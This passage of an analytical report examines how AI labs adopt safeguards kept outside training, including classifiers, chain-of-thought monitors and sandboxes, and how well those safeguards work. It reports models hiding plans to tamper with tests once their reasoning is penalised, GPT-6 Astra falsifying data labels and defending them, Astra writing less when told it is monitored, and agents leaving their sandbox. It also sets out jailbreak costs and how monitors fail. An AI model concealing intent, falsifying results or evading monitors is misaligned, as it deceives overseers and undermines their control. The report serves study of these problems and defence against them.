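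The safeguards can also be compared with other requirements in the same policy, which led to less action. ASL-3 included a security standard meant to prevent theft of the model's weights. Anthropic added more than 100 security controls, but on 14 May 2025 it also narrowed the standard to exclude sophisticated insiders. Previously, the standard had excluded only the most sophisticated insiders working for a state. The requirements expected at ASL-4, which staff understood to include protecting the weights from state-backed attackers, led to even less. According to *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, they seemed so daunting that the urgency behind the ASL-3 work disappeared, and the company felt pressure to conclude that its models hadn't reached the threshold.

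So the same company, under the same kind of commitment, moved much faster on jailbreaks than on security against state attackers, partly because engineers already knew roughly how to build classifiers. A commitment can speed up work on a safeguard like that, but it doesn't produce one that engineers don't yet know how to build.

The policy also influenced the company even though it was not law. Anthropic (2026) calls it a "voluntary framework", and version 3.0 dropped the implied promise to pause alone. Its author doubts that any frontier company would pause for long because of such a document. He or she thinks the policy was influential mostly because everyone at the company knew that leaders had publicly declared the goal, so anyone who obstructed it could expect to be challenged.

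### OpenAI's thresholds

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires safeguards at two levels of capability. OpenAI can release a model with "High" capability in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity only once it has safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. A model with "Critical" capability also needs them during development, and OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified which safeguards would be adequate.

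The framework leaves OpenAI a wide choice of methods. To show that users can't misuse a model, the company can argue that the model is robust, that monitoring would stop a malicious user in time, or that only trustworthy people have access. One of these arguments may be enough for a given route to harm. The examples under robustness include the training-side techniques of refusal training, filtering the training data and removing dangerous knowledge from a trained model, while the examples under monitoring and access are applied outside training.

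The list for misaligned models is just as mixed. OpenAI can argue that the model can't act alone, that it has good values or follows instructions reliably, that overseers would catch harmful actions, or that the surrounding system prevents them. OpenAI says its examples aren't a definitive checklist. It may also relax its requirements if a competitor releases an equally dangerous model without comparable safeguards, provided it says so publicly and stays more protective than the competitor.

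OpenAI's rules state the required result more plainly than Anthropic's do, and they are harder to connect with any particular date. Since April 2025, they have required safeguards against misalignment before OpenAI uses a model rated High in cybersecurity internally on a large scale. The company began monitoring its internal coding agents about six months later, but the timing doesn't show that the rule led to the monitoring. Fifteen months after OpenAI adopted the rule, the evaluations behind the Hugging Face incident still had no such monitors. Those evaluations may not have counted as large-scale internal use, in which case the rule didn't cover the activity where the danger arose.

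### Laws that came later

European and Californian rules can't explain the first wave of adoption, because they came after it. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers can follow to show that they comply with the AI Act, appeared in July 2025. California enacted its Transparency in Frontier AI Act that September. By then constitutional classifiers had been in use for months and moderation filters for years. Companies may have acted early because they saw regulation coming, but Anthropic's account of its decision on Opus 4 doesn't rely on that motive.

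OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* sets out how the company meets both sets of rules. It covers risks such as a single incident that kills more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. OpenAI assesses the risk that remains after its safeguards, and doesn't release a model if that risk is above an acceptable level. The framework again requires a result, which a company could reach by training, external safeguards or both. OpenAI benefits from reading the rules in a way that allows this choice, and a regulator could read them more strictly.

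The laws may still favour external safeguards indirectly. OpenAI has to report certain serious incidents to the authorities, so it must first detect them. Its procedure starts with automated monitoring and reports from employees, users and the press. For harmful manipulation, such as campaigns to influence elections, OpenAI argues that monitoring after release may work better than testing before it. Better training would reduce the number of incidents, but the company would still need another way to detect those that occurred.

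Safeguards may also influence laws. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* observes that policymakers care a great deal about what is feasible without slowing the industry, so they find it much easier to require what companies already do. If so, a safeguard that developers adopt early is more likely to become a legal requirement, and a later observer could mistake the law for the reason developers adopted it.

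### Incidents and commerce

In August 2026 OpenAI expanded its monitoring, even though the expansion delayed training and took computing power equal to about 20% of the amount being monitored. Two of the main engineering advantages of external safeguards are supposed to be that they use little computing power and don't delay training. OpenAI's decision to go ahead without either advantage is hard to reconcile with the idea that companies adopt these safeguards because they use little computing power.

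The Hugging Face incident is the obvious cause, and Infosecurity Magazine reports that OpenAI linked its greater urgency to the incident. There was also a second cause. On 7 August, less than three weeks after announcing its involvement in the incident, OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security controls, because its evaluations suggested that the model might have Critical capability in cybersecurity. The Preparedness Framework requires safeguards for such a model during development. OpenAI would therefore have needed stronger protections that month even if its agents had never left their sandbox, though it might have chosen less expensive ones.

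In response to the incident, OpenAI also announced additional measures in reinforcement learning to discourage deception, attempts to get around safeguards, and reward hacking (earning a high score without doing the intended task). The monitoring became compulsory for some work immediately, while the effect of the training changes will depend on the next models. In an emergency, companies therefore seem to rely first on safeguards they can switch on immediately, even if they also want to change training.

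Commercial pressure is less visible but probably important. When a company has promised not to release a model without certain protections, adding them becomes the quickest way to sell it. Anthropic could accept classifiers that needed almost a quarter more computing power in tests if the alternative was a later launch or a public retreat from its policy. OpenAI was in a similar position with Astra, because 20% for monitoring costs less than leaving a flagship model idle. On this view, adoption depends on the cost of the safeguard relative to the cost of delay, which rises after a commitment or an incident.

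Neither a capability threshold nor a public disaster forced OpenAI to introduce its first content filter for GPT-3. The motive was probably commercial, since a company that sells to strangers has obvious reasons to offer them a filter, but this is an inference.

### Who proposed it, and against what threat?

Two other factors could create a misleading link between external safeguards and faster adoption. Developers may adopt their own inventions faster than other people's, and they may act faster against misuse than against misalignment. The table below sorts the techniques from the adoption record by whether the developer invented them and whether they target misuse or misalignment. It leaves out Llama Guard, which has no dated use, and reinforcement learning from human feedback, which OpenAI first deployed mainly to make its models follow instructions.

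| | Mainly against misuse | Mainly against misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| **External, from a frontier developer** | Moderation classifiers; constitutional classifiers | Chain-of-thought monitoring |
| **External, from an outside group** | None | AI control |
| **Training-side, from a frontier developer** | Constitutional AI; instruction hierarchy; deliberative alignment | Debate |
| **Training-side, from an outside group** | None | None |

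Some of the sorting is debatable. For instance, Anthropic also developed constitutional AI to supervise models with less human labour, which is partly a response to misalignment.

The left-hand column allows the fairest comparison because all five techniques in it came from frontier developers and address misuse. The two external techniques took zero and four months to reach a frontier model, and the three training methods took zero, three and eight months. A real difference could easily go unnoticed with so few cases, but they show no sign that adding a safeguard outside training saved much time.

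Adoption times divide more clearly by threat. All five misuse techniques arrived within eight months, while only one of the three misalignment techniques in the right-hand column did. One likely reason is that misuse is easier to test. Anthropic can pay people to extract answers about weapons and count how many they get, but testers can't be sure that a misaligned model is performing as well as it can. OpenAI also defines its levels for cyberattacks and weapons fairly concretely but describes most of its levels for loss of control as exploratory, so it can't easily say that it has met a standard for loss of control.

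In its first policy, Anthropic promised two external safeguards for ASL-3 models. It would use classifiers against misuse by customers, and it would log all internal use, including during training, and watch for "unexpected attempts by AI systems to take real-world actions". The classifiers led to a research paper, a public challenge and a detailed report on their release. By May 2025 the ASL-3 deployment standard no longer mentioned models acting on their own. Anthropic may have monitored its agents without publishing much about this, but the public commitment against misuse plainly fared better.

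Anthropic later faced a similar doubt, as it became increasingly difficult to rule out that its models had crossed a threshold for automated AI research that would require it to address misalignment. In February 2026 it concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 hadn't crossed the threshold and published a report on the risk that the model might commit sabotage. That report was the most visible response, whereas doubt about weapons had led to a new safeguard on a released model.

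The effect of in-house authorship is harder to judge because only AI control came from outside the companies. It was also aimed at misalignment, and either fact could explain its slow adoption. Authorship probably matters, because a company's own researchers can see its traffic, test on unreleased models and persuade the many colleagues whose help they need. But it isn't enough, since OpenAI's own researchers proposed debate, which still hasn't been adopted.

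### Comparisons that could settle it

To tell how much being separate from training affected whether a safeguard was adopted, we would need to compare pairs of techniques that differ in little else. Ideally, both would come from the same company at about the same time, address the same threat and do equally well in tests, but only one would change the model's training. Anthropic's early work on jailbreaks comes close, but the training method failed, so the company had no real choice between the two.

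OpenAI's response to the Hugging Face incident may provide a better test of how much sooner safeguards can be deployed when they are separate from training. In the same update, OpenAI announced both monitoring and changes to reinforcement learning in response to the incident. If it releases the first model trained with those changes within a few months, keeping the monitors separate from training will have made them available only a few months sooner. However, work on the monitors started earlier, since OpenAI had been using a version of them on its coding agents since 2025.

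We need more proposals from outside the companies to test whether who proposes a safeguard affects its adoption. Suppose independent groups publish ten filters against biological misuse and ten methods for removing dangerous biology from training data, all with good results. If developers adopt most of the filters within two years but few of the training methods, ease of engineering is probably the reason. If they adopt almost none of either, who proposed the safeguard matters more than how easy it is to build.

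We could test whether the type of threat affects when companies adopt a safeguard by following a single tool. Companies can use activation probes to look for weapons-related content or for signs that an agent is misbehaving, and the engineering is much the same. If a company repeatedly deploys probes against misuse long before it deploys them against misalignment, the difficulty of attaching a probe can't explain the delay.

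All of these comparisons would need the date a company decided to use each technique, as well as the dates of the paper and the release. For constitutional classifiers, the October 2024 plan puts that decision at least seven months before Opus 4 launched. No comparable document is public for most of the other techniques.

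## Are these safeguards really independent of training?

By definition, a developer can remove an external safeguard without retraining the model it protects. But retraining the model can still stop the safeguard from working. A sandbox can contain a new model much as it contained the old one, but a monitor that reads a model's reasoning works only if that reasoning is still informative after training.

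### What a new model does to an old safeguard

The table starts with the safeguards that depend least on the protected model's training and ends with those that depend most.

| Safeguard | Training the safeguard itself needs | What the developer must redo for a new model | How the model's training could weaken it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox and access limits | None | Test whether the new model can get out | By making the model more capable |
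| Text classifier | A training run of its own | Usually tests and perhaps a new threshold | The model could get better at writing in disguise |
| Monitor of actions only | None, if a general-purpose model does the job | Tests | The model could learn to make harmful actions look routine |
| Activation probe | A short run on the model's activations | Train the probe again | Any change in the weights can shift the activations |
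| Chain-of-thought monitor | None, if a general-purpose model does the job | Measure again how informative the reasoning is | The reasoning could become shorter, vaguer or misleading |
| Self-assessment | Some training of the protected model | Train and test the skill again | The model could become less honest or a worse judge |

The order is a judgement, and neighbouring rows could change places.

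Anthropic's text classifiers may need little change when the model they guard changes. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, classifiers built from Claude Haiku 3.5 guarded both Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4, and a later one built from Haiku 4.5 also guarded Opus 4. In earlier tests, the robustness of the whole system depended mainly on the classifier. Training the guarded model can still indirectly affect how much protection a classifier gives. Opus 4 lost much of its accuracy when it wrote in disguised form, but if a later model can do this without that loss, the unchanged classifier will protect less.

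If a new model has more layers than the old one, a probe that reads every layer has no learned weights for the extra activations. Even if the layers match, training may have changed what the activations represent. The developer can run the same labelled conversations through the new model and fit a new probe to the results, but only once the new weights exist. Text classifiers can be tested around an older model before then, so probes lose part of that head start. During reinforcement learning, the weights change at every step, so a probe fitted early in the run later reads a slightly different model, and someone has to check whether the change is harmless.

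Self-assessment depends on the protected model in a more basic way, because the same weights produce both the conduct and the assessment of it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) suggests how much honesty can vary between models. In a simulated research task run by Apollo Research, GPT-5.6 Sol falsified data labels in 36 of 100 runs, and its successor, GPT-6 Astra, did so in 17 of 10,000. When asked follow-up questions, Astra sometimes repeated its false claims or failed to correct them. Apollo was reluctant to draw strong conclusions from the low rate because Astra often recognised that it was being tested. A model that falsifies data and then defends it would presumably also give an unreliable report of its own conduct, and a company can't assume that the next version will be as honest as the last.

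### Why rewarding good-looking reasoning can backfire

The monitor in chain-of-thought monitoring can be an ordinary language model with suitable instructions, so the method at first seems almost independent of training. In the March 2025 OpenAI paper *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues had one model check the reasoning of another, o3-mini, for reward hacking while it worked on programming tasks. Reading the reasoning could be far more effective than reading only actions and outputs, and GPT-4o could serve as the monitor despite being weaker than o3-mini.

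An obvious next step is to penalise the model whenever its reasoning reveals an intention to cheat. Suppose that a model has to repair a program and earns 1 point if the program passes its tests. An honest repair passes 30% of the time, while tampering with the tests always works. The developer subtracts a penalty when the grader sees a plan to tamper in the reasoning, so the reward is

$$R = r - \lambda m$$

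where $r$ is 1 if the tests pass, $m$ is 1 if the grader sees the plan, and $\lambda$ is the size of the penalty. With $\lambda = 1$, honest work earns 0.3 points on average and open cheating earns nothing. Cheating without mentioning it earns the full point.

The penalty may seem to work at first, because in most attempts to cheat the model writes down its plan and scores badly. But sooner or later the model cheats without happening to write down the plan. That attempt scores higher than an average honest one, and training makes similar attempts more likely, even if the model doesn't understand that anyone is watching. Without the penalty, cheating scores the same whether or not the model writes down the plan, so the reward gives it no incentive to leave the plan out. The model may go on cheating, but the monitor can still detect it.

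Baker and colleagues found this kind of concealment in practice. OpenAI's *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* later summarized the result, explaining that rewarding a model for reasoning that looks aligned could lead it to omit incriminating thoughts when it misbehaves. OpenAI therefore adopted a policy against directly grading chains of thought when it trains reasoning models.

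### A fragile opportunity

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (July 2025) repeated the warning. Its authors included researchers from OpenAI and also from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Redwood Research and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models. They recommended more research on monitoring chains of thought, while acknowledging that monitoring would miss some misbehaviour. The paper's subtitle calls the opportunity "fragile".

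In the talk *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, OpenAI researcher Korbak (2025) gives two reasons why chain-of-thought monitoring works at all. The first is that a transformer, the usual kind of language model, passes each token through a fixed number of layers, which limits how much it can work out before it writes something down. For a hard problem, it has to write out intermediate steps and read them back. The second is that models are bad at keeping information out of their reasoning, even when the user tells them to.

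Korbak also lists four ways monitoring a model's reasoning could stop working. The reasoning could drift away from readable English, or developers could train on it directly. Training aimed at something else could change it indirectly. Developers could also adopt architectures that do more of the reasoning in activations, where nobody can read it. All four result from how developers build and train the model, so improving the monitor can't prevent them.

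### Can a model steer its own reasoning?

In March 2026, OpenAI began reporting CoT controllability, a measure of Korbak's second reason, with GPT-5.4 Thinking. Testers give the model a problem and a rule its reasoning must follow, such as a genetics question and a ban on the word "chromosome". A low score is good for monitoring because a model that can't follow such a rule probably can't disguise its intentions in its reasoning either. According to The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning*, GPT-5.4 Thinking followed the rule 0.3% of the time when its reasoning ran to 10,000 characters.

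The accompanying study tested more than 13 models. They followed rules about their reasoning between 0.1% of the time (DeepSeek R1) and 36.1% of the time (Claude 3.7 Sonnet), with most below 10%. They followed rules about their final answers more often, between 37.8% and 69.3% of the time. One model told to avoid the word "XOR" used it, wrote that this was a mistake, and then used it four more times. Reinforcement learning also reduced the controllability of reasoning more than tenfold, so further training seemed to make reasoning harder to fake.

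GPT-6 Astra, released six months later, reversed this. OpenAI reports that Astra followed the rule 60.9% of the time when its reasoning was between 750 and 1,250 tokens long, compared with 16.1% for Sol and 1.7% for the older GPT-5.5 Thinking. GPT-5.4's 0.3% isn't directly comparable, since longer reasoning is harder to control. In one example, the testers told Astra not to think about the question, and it wrote about sunlight on a wooden desk and still gave the right answer. In its own test, UK AISI found that Astra complied 93% of the time and Sol 48%.

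Reinforcement learning lowered controllability in the models studied earlier, but in Astra, which was trained a few months later, controllability rose during this training. Developers therefore have to repeat these measurements for each new model, much as they have to refit a probe.

The March study tested whether models can follow a rule about wording, which is also only a stand-in for the real concern that a model might hide its aims for reasons of its own. The study didn't test for that, and low controllability wouldn't rule out other ways for reasoning to become uninformative.

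### The drop in monitorability

OpenAI measures monitorability more directly with the tests that Guan, Wang and colleagues, in *Monitoring Monitorability*, introduced in December 2025. Some tests slip a hint into the task and ask whether the monitor can tell that it influenced the answer. Others ask which steps the model took to solve a problem, or whether its work has a property such as reward hacking that the testers can check independently. The score combines the share of real cases the monitor detects with the share of innocent cases it correctly leaves alone:

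$$\text{score} = \text{TPR} \times \text{TNR}$$

A monitor that detects 80% of real cases and clears 90% of innocent ones scores 0.72 (0.8 × 0.9), while one that flags everything scores zero because it clears no innocent cases.

By this measure, Astra's reasoning was less informative than Sol's at most lengths. The gap came mainly from shorter reasoning that left out information the monitor needed, and Astra also produced empty or nearly empty reasoning more often. The gap mostly closed when both models reasoned at length, but it remained on a few tasks, including one about destructive actions. Wording also mattered. In programming tasks that couldn't be solved honestly, Sol tended to describe its workaround as bypassing a constraint, while Astra often described the same thing as ordinary code cleanup. OpenAI doesn't think this necessarily shows deliberate concealment.

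Telling a model about a monitor can also make the monitor less effective. OpenAI instructed Astra to attack a decoy system while a monitor read only its reasoning. The monitor caught every attack when the instructions didn't mention monitoring. When they did, Astra wrote much less and the monitor caught substantially fewer attacks, although nobody had asked the model to hide anything. A monitor that also had access to Astra's actions still caught every attack.

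OpenAI found no sign that Astra could hide complex reasoning inside innocent text. When testers gave it secret mathematics problems that it could solve only by writing out the steps, the full monitor always detected this. The company infers that the risk may be largely limited to misbehaviour that doesn't need written reasoning. *astra is hard to monitor* objects that a task can require notes without requiring incriminating ones. A conspirator can write down train times without writing down what the journey is for. The objection seems right, and the test doesn't answer it. The mathematics was itself the forbidden activity, so the notes Astra needed were also the evidence the monitor was looking for.

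### What caused it?

OpenAI found that controllability rose together with what models can do without written reasoning. UK AISI estimates that without it, Astra can solve mathematics problems that take people about 31 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for Sol, though Astra may have seen some of the problems in training. OpenAI is fairly confident that it put no significant direct pressure on Astra's reasoning, and quite confident that changes in architecture don't explain the rise in controllability.

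*An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026), an essay by OpenAI's chief scientist, offers a similar explanation. Better pretraining lets models do more without writing anything down, and models are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning. Pachocki adds another cause, which is that reasoning now mixes with messages to people, tool calls and exchanges with other AI systems. OpenAI has to supervise many of those interactions, which makes it harder to keep them separate from the reasoning it wants to leave unsupervised.

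*astra is hard to monitor* argues that the drop is too large for this account to explain. It estimates from the earlier trend and Astra's general ability that Astra should have managed five-to-nine-minute problems without written reasoning. Other possible causes it suggests include accidental pressure on the reasoning, pretraining data that now contains many descriptions of monitoring, and recurrent depth, also called the looped transformer. A looped transformer processes the same text several times before writing the next token, so it can do more reasoning without writing it down. In a public reply, Pachocki said that the depth of computation in OpenAI's current models was within a factor of two of GPT-4's.

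If that is accurate, the loops probably account for little of the drop. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new, more efficient AI architecture* (2026) found that several safety experts worried less about Astra itself than about the precedent, because other companies might take the technique further until nobody could read any of a model's reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry-wide standard for monitorability.

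OpenAI hasn't published enough for outsiders to settle the dispute, but every proposed explanation concerns how OpenAI built or trained the model. What developers should do next depends on the cause. They can undo accidental training pressure or a change in architecture, but if greater ability is the main cause, each better model may weaken the monitor even when the company follows all its own rules.

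### Reasoning that graders saw by accident

OpenAI's rule against grading reasoning was hard to follow. In 2026 OpenAI disclosed that graders had seen chains of thought in some reinforcement learning runs for several released models: GPT-5.4 Thinking, the Instant models from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4, GPT-5.3 mini and GPT-5.4 mini. It discovered the problem only after building an automated system to look for it. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* notes that Anthropic made a similar mistake, exposing reasoning in 8% of reinforcement learning episodes for Claude Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

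OpenAI found no clear loss of monitorability. The graders' access to the reasoning had no easily measured effect on their scores, and the monitorability score stayed fairly constant over the affected stages. OpenAI also repeated the training for GPT-5.4 Instant and saw no effect on the monitorability score. Redwood's reviewer, who had seen an early draft and asked for more information, judged that this evidence removed about 80% of the concern the accident would otherwise have caused.

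The remaining concern is that the accident may have taught the model to leave out rare remarks about misaligned goals. The affected grader handled 1.5% of GPT-5.4 Thinking's trajectories. The reviewer considers a case where the model mentioned a misaligned goal in 0.1% of those and got a lower reward for it. That would be about 15 trajectories in every million (the review gives a figure ten times higher, apparently by mistake). The model could learn never to mention such a goal while the rest of its reasoning and its monitorability score stayed the same. Reinforcement learning at this scale is so large that even a tiny affected share might exceed the training in most published experiments on the subject, though the corrected figure weakens that argument. The reviewer puts the chance that the accident suppressed such remarks at perhaps 3%.

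A model trained this way might still reveal a harmful plan while carrying it out, so the monitor would keep much of its value for detecting such plans. But the developer would lose early evidence that the model had harmful goals, evidence that might have prompted a change in training.

The review also warns against treating the rule as sufficient. To see why, let $c$ be the reasoning a model writes about a task $x$, and let $a$ be its answer. A simple reinforcement learning step changes the weights in the direction

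$$R\,\big(\nabla \log p(c \mid x) + \nabla \log p(a \mid x, c)\big)$$

Each $\nabla \log p$ is the change in the weights that would make its text more likely. The reward $R$ multiplies both terms, so it alters the reasoning even if the grader sees only the answer. The reasoning and the answer also come from the same weights, so a habit of leaving something out of answers can spread to the reasoning, as researchers have observed. OpenAI also sometimes trains new models on the outputs of older ones, which could pass on any damage. Redwood's reviewer thinks either effect may well matter more than the small amount of accidental grading.

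### What the monitor rules out

A chain-of-thought monitor needs no new training method, but it restricts how the developer can train the model. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI guidelines published on 29 September 2026 recommend that automated graders not see a model's step-by-step reasoning. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, so they don't address architecture or the use of older models' outputs in other stages of training.

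The restriction has real drawbacks. Shorter reasoning takes less compute to generate, so a developer would like to reward it directly. The Decoder lists this among the things that could make reasoning less faithful, along with rewarding it for being readable or consistent in style. Even rewarding clear explanations to help the monitor could produce explanations that are clear but wrong. The restriction also prevents graders from using the reasoning when they decide the reward, although Baker and colleagues showed that reasoning can reveal reward hacking far better than actions do.

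The rule has also affected products. Pachocki writes that OpenAI hid the chain of thought from users of o1-preview, its first reasoning model, mainly to protect the reasoning from supervision pressure in the long run. If customers read the reasoning, they will complain when it is rude, confusing or alarming, and the company will be tempted to train those qualities away. A secondary reason for hiding it was to stop others from training their own models on it.

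Compliance takes continuing work, because a chain-of-thought monitor's team has to know what every grader in every run can see. Both OpenAI and Anthropic got that wrong across several models. A text classifier's team can do most of its job without knowing how colleagues train the protected model. Korbak recommends that developers use measures of monitorability when they decide how to train and whether to deploy, and thinks this has no significant downside. OpenAI has promised not to accept further decline in monitorability "beyond a limit" unless it finds new ways to show that a model's alignment carries over to new situations. It hasn't named the limit, but if it does and keeps to it, it might have to drop a training method or withhold a model to preserve an external safeguard.

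### Training on what a monitor finds

Companies use monitors to improve alignment as well as to raise alarms. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for Astra describes monitoring as valuable partly because it shows where alignment could improve. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks* reports that, by OpenAI's account, reading chains of thought has helped its researchers reduce misaligned behaviour. Developers would reasonably want to correct a fault they found this way, but any correction sends information from the monitor back into training, and how it gets there matters a great deal.

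The most dangerous way for a monitor to influence training is through the reward, which OpenAI avoids with its misalignment monitors. It is safer for people to act on what the monitor finds. If it finds a model planning to tamper with its tests, engineers can repair the tests so that tampering no longer works, or write a grader that detects tampering from the changed files. OpenAI's September guidelines likewise recommend tuning graders to penalise models that exploit their test environments. The reward then depends on what the model did, with no extra penalty for mentioning the plan. The training could still affect the model's reasoning.

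Human decisions can also put pressure on the reasoning, though more slowly. If a company trains eight versions of a model and releases the one that sets off the fewest alarms, it may have picked the best-behaved version or the one whose reasoning reveals least. Choosing among eight versions applies far less selection than rewarding millions of trajectories, but a company that does this with every release will gradually favour models that its monitors don't flag.

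As a precaution, a company could keep a monitor that nobody uses to adjust training, and compare its results with those of the monitors that staff do use. OpenAI already does something similar with jailbreaks. It trained Astra to resist prompts written by attacker models, and took half the prompts in each of its fixed jailbreak tests from an attacker it had kept out of training. A separate monitor would lose its independence once engineers started fixing whatever it found, so the company would need to replace it from time to time.

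The same problem applies to the replacements OpenAI is considering for chain-of-thought monitoring. If a probe's score became part of the reward, the model could learn internal patterns the probe doesn't detect. Another option is "confessions", in which the developer trains the model to report its own misconduct. This could work when the written reasoning is short or missing, but the monitor would be a product of the training it is meant to check.

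## How well do they work, and what do they leave uncovered?

A developer can switch on a safeguard in a day, but measuring how much harm it prevents takes far longer. The adoption record shows when each safeguard went into service, but not how well it worked. Outside testers have measured how hard the protections against misuse are to bypass, and their results vary enormously between models. There is much less evidence about how well safeguards work against misalignment.

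### How long experts need

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has studied more than 30 frontier systems since November 2023. Its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* states that AISI's testers found a universal jailbreak for every system they tried. The answers they extracted were nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no safeguards.

AISI compared how long an expert needed to get past the safeguards on two leading systems released six months apart, using requests about biological misuse. On the older system, the expert took 10 minutes to find and apply a weakness that was already public. The newer one took more than seven hours and required a new attack, about 40 times the effort. AISI expects a novice would take far longer.

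Seven hours is still less than a working day, and an attacker who finds a jailbreak can reuse or share it until the developer fixes it. The protection therefore depends on how quickly the developer fixes jailbreaks as well as on how long the first one takes to find.

The 40-fold figure also reflects more than external safeguards. AISI links the improvement to real-time monitoring such as Anthropic's constitutional classifiers, training methods such as OpenAI's deliberative alignment, and more effort to find and fix jailbreaks. The figure compares two different systems, so part of the gap may come from how much each developer invested. AISI also found that basic, widely available jailbreaks still worked on some very recent systems.

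Protection also varies by subject. In the December 2025 talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025) put the time needed for a jailbreak at five hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. A classifier trained to recognise one kind of request does little to stop others. Questions about biological weapons are also easier to block than, say, questions about hacking, because fewer of them have an innocent use. Some systems answered certain malicious requests without any jailbreak.

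More capable models aren't reliably harder to break. AISI compared models' scores on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, with how often attacks from a public competition succeeded against them. The scores accounted for less than a tenth of the variation in attack success (R² = 0.097). AISI concludes that robustness depends mostly on how much work the developer puts into defences.

Expert hours may also become a less useful measure as attackers automate their attacks. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

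### What a break costs

FAR.AI, a non-profit research organisation, measures robustness by estimating how much money an attacker using its tools would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak. It counts an attack as universal if it succeeds on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), it ran several hundred thousand prompts against four leading models under identical conditions.

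Grok 4.5 had the weakest safeguards in FAR.AI's tests. An attack that worked in every domain tested cost $58 to develop, and one for cyberattacks alone cost $24. Jailbreaking Gemini 3.1 Pro also cost under $300. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimates that finding one with the same approach would cost more than $14,000. All four models were on the market in July 2026, so an attacker refused by one could try another.

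FAR.AI describes its results as a lower bound. It tested a selection of known attacks, held some back, and assumed an attacker who makes little effort. For some models, an expert could find about ten times as many universal jailbreaks. FAR.AI also had some familiarity with the systems that did well. *Constitutional Classifiers++* thanks FAR.AI and AISI for attacking various versions of Anthropic's classifiers, so Anthropic may have already repaired some of the weaknesses that FAR.AI knew to look for.

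The classifiers around Sol were probably stopping much of what the model let through. OpenAI reports that Sol refused 59% of requests in its tests of jailbreaks for cyberattacks, a figure that appears to measure the model's trained refusals. FAR.AI couldn't break the system with the classifiers in place, although its test used different attacks from OpenAI's. Developers are also still getting large improvements from training. OpenAI used new training techniques for GPT-6 Astra, and the refusal rate rose to 91.5%.

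Whether testers find a jailbreak also depends heavily on who is testing. In 569,000 queries, Anthropic's paid attackers found no universal jailbreak for its two-classifier cascade, meaning one that made it answer every target question in detail, but the researchers concede in a footnote that experts outside the programme did find some. Paid attackers also found no universal jailbreak in about 1,700 hours of testing the final version, but that result deserves some caution because the programme had missed the ones in the cascade.

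### Which breaks matter

People who test safeguards don't always agree on whether one has failed. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that a hacker claimed to have jailbroken Claude Fable 5 with a prompt shortly after its launch, and that Anthropic denied it was a real jailbreak. Headlines don't distinguish between attacks that extract something anyone could look up and attacks that unlock everything the model can do.

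The Frontier Model Forum has drafted a scale for grading jailbreaks, loosely modelled on CVSS, the system security teams use to rate software flaws. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* describes four components, each scored from 0 to 3. The draft focuses on cyberattacks.

| Component | A score of 0 | A score of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | The attacker gets nothing beyond what existing models and tools offer | The model performs about as well as it would with no safeguards |
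| Capability scope | The jailbreak works for one specific action or target | It works, without redesign, across at least two unrelated kinds of attack |
| Ease of deployment | A skilled person has to steer it | A novice can use it, with little effort, to automate an attack |
| Ease of discovery | Finding it takes great expense, privileged access or special infrastructure | Anyone can look it up |

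The first two components measure severity and the last two measure likelihood. Together they give a rating from low to critical. Capability gain counts most and limits how far the other scores can move the result. Because the Forum measures the gain against whatever else is available, the baseline will shift as models improve. A jailbreak that rates as serious in 2026 could rate zero in 2028, even if neither the jailbreak nor the model changes, because less guarded tools have become as capable.

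That makes sense for deciding which repairs are urgent. But it would make the scale a poor measure of whether safeguards are improving, because ratings could fall for reasons unrelated to any safeguard. The Forum is taking comments until 21 December 2026 and advises against relying on the scale before then. The Forum's members also build the models the scale would apply to.

A common scale helps only if developers hear about the jailbreaks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, argue that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know of it, but that researchers have no safe and reliable way to report one. Gleave runs FAR.AI, which finds jailbreaks and so has an interest in better reporting arrangements, but the complaint is reasonable. If a researcher keeps quiet for fear of the consequences, anyone else who finds the weakness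 can still exploit it.

### When two checks share a blind spot

Developers expect individual safeguards to fail, so they combine several. How much this helps depends on whether the safeguards fail on the same cases.

Suppose that a system has two checks, either of which can block a request, and that each misses 10% of harmful requests. The share that gets past both is

$$P(\text{both miss}) = P(\text{first misses}) \times P(\text{second misses} \mid \text{first misses})$$

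If the errors are independent, the second check misses 10% of what the first one missed, and only 1% gets through. But the requests that fool one check are often the difficult ones, and they may well fool the other. If the second check misses 60% of what the first missed, 6% gets through. For 1,000 harmful requests, the numbers are:

| | Second check catches | Second check misses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
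| **First check catches** | 860 | 40 | 900 |
| **First check misses** | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| **Total** | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |

Each check still misses 100 requests, but 60 harmful requests get through. A developer who tested the checks separately and multiplied their miss rates would expect 10.

A cascade, by contrast, stops a request only if both checks catch it. In the table above, it would stop 860 requests and miss 140, or 14%. If the errors were independent, it would miss 19%. The first stage therefore has to be very sensitive, and a cascade doesn't add protection the way two separate barriers do.

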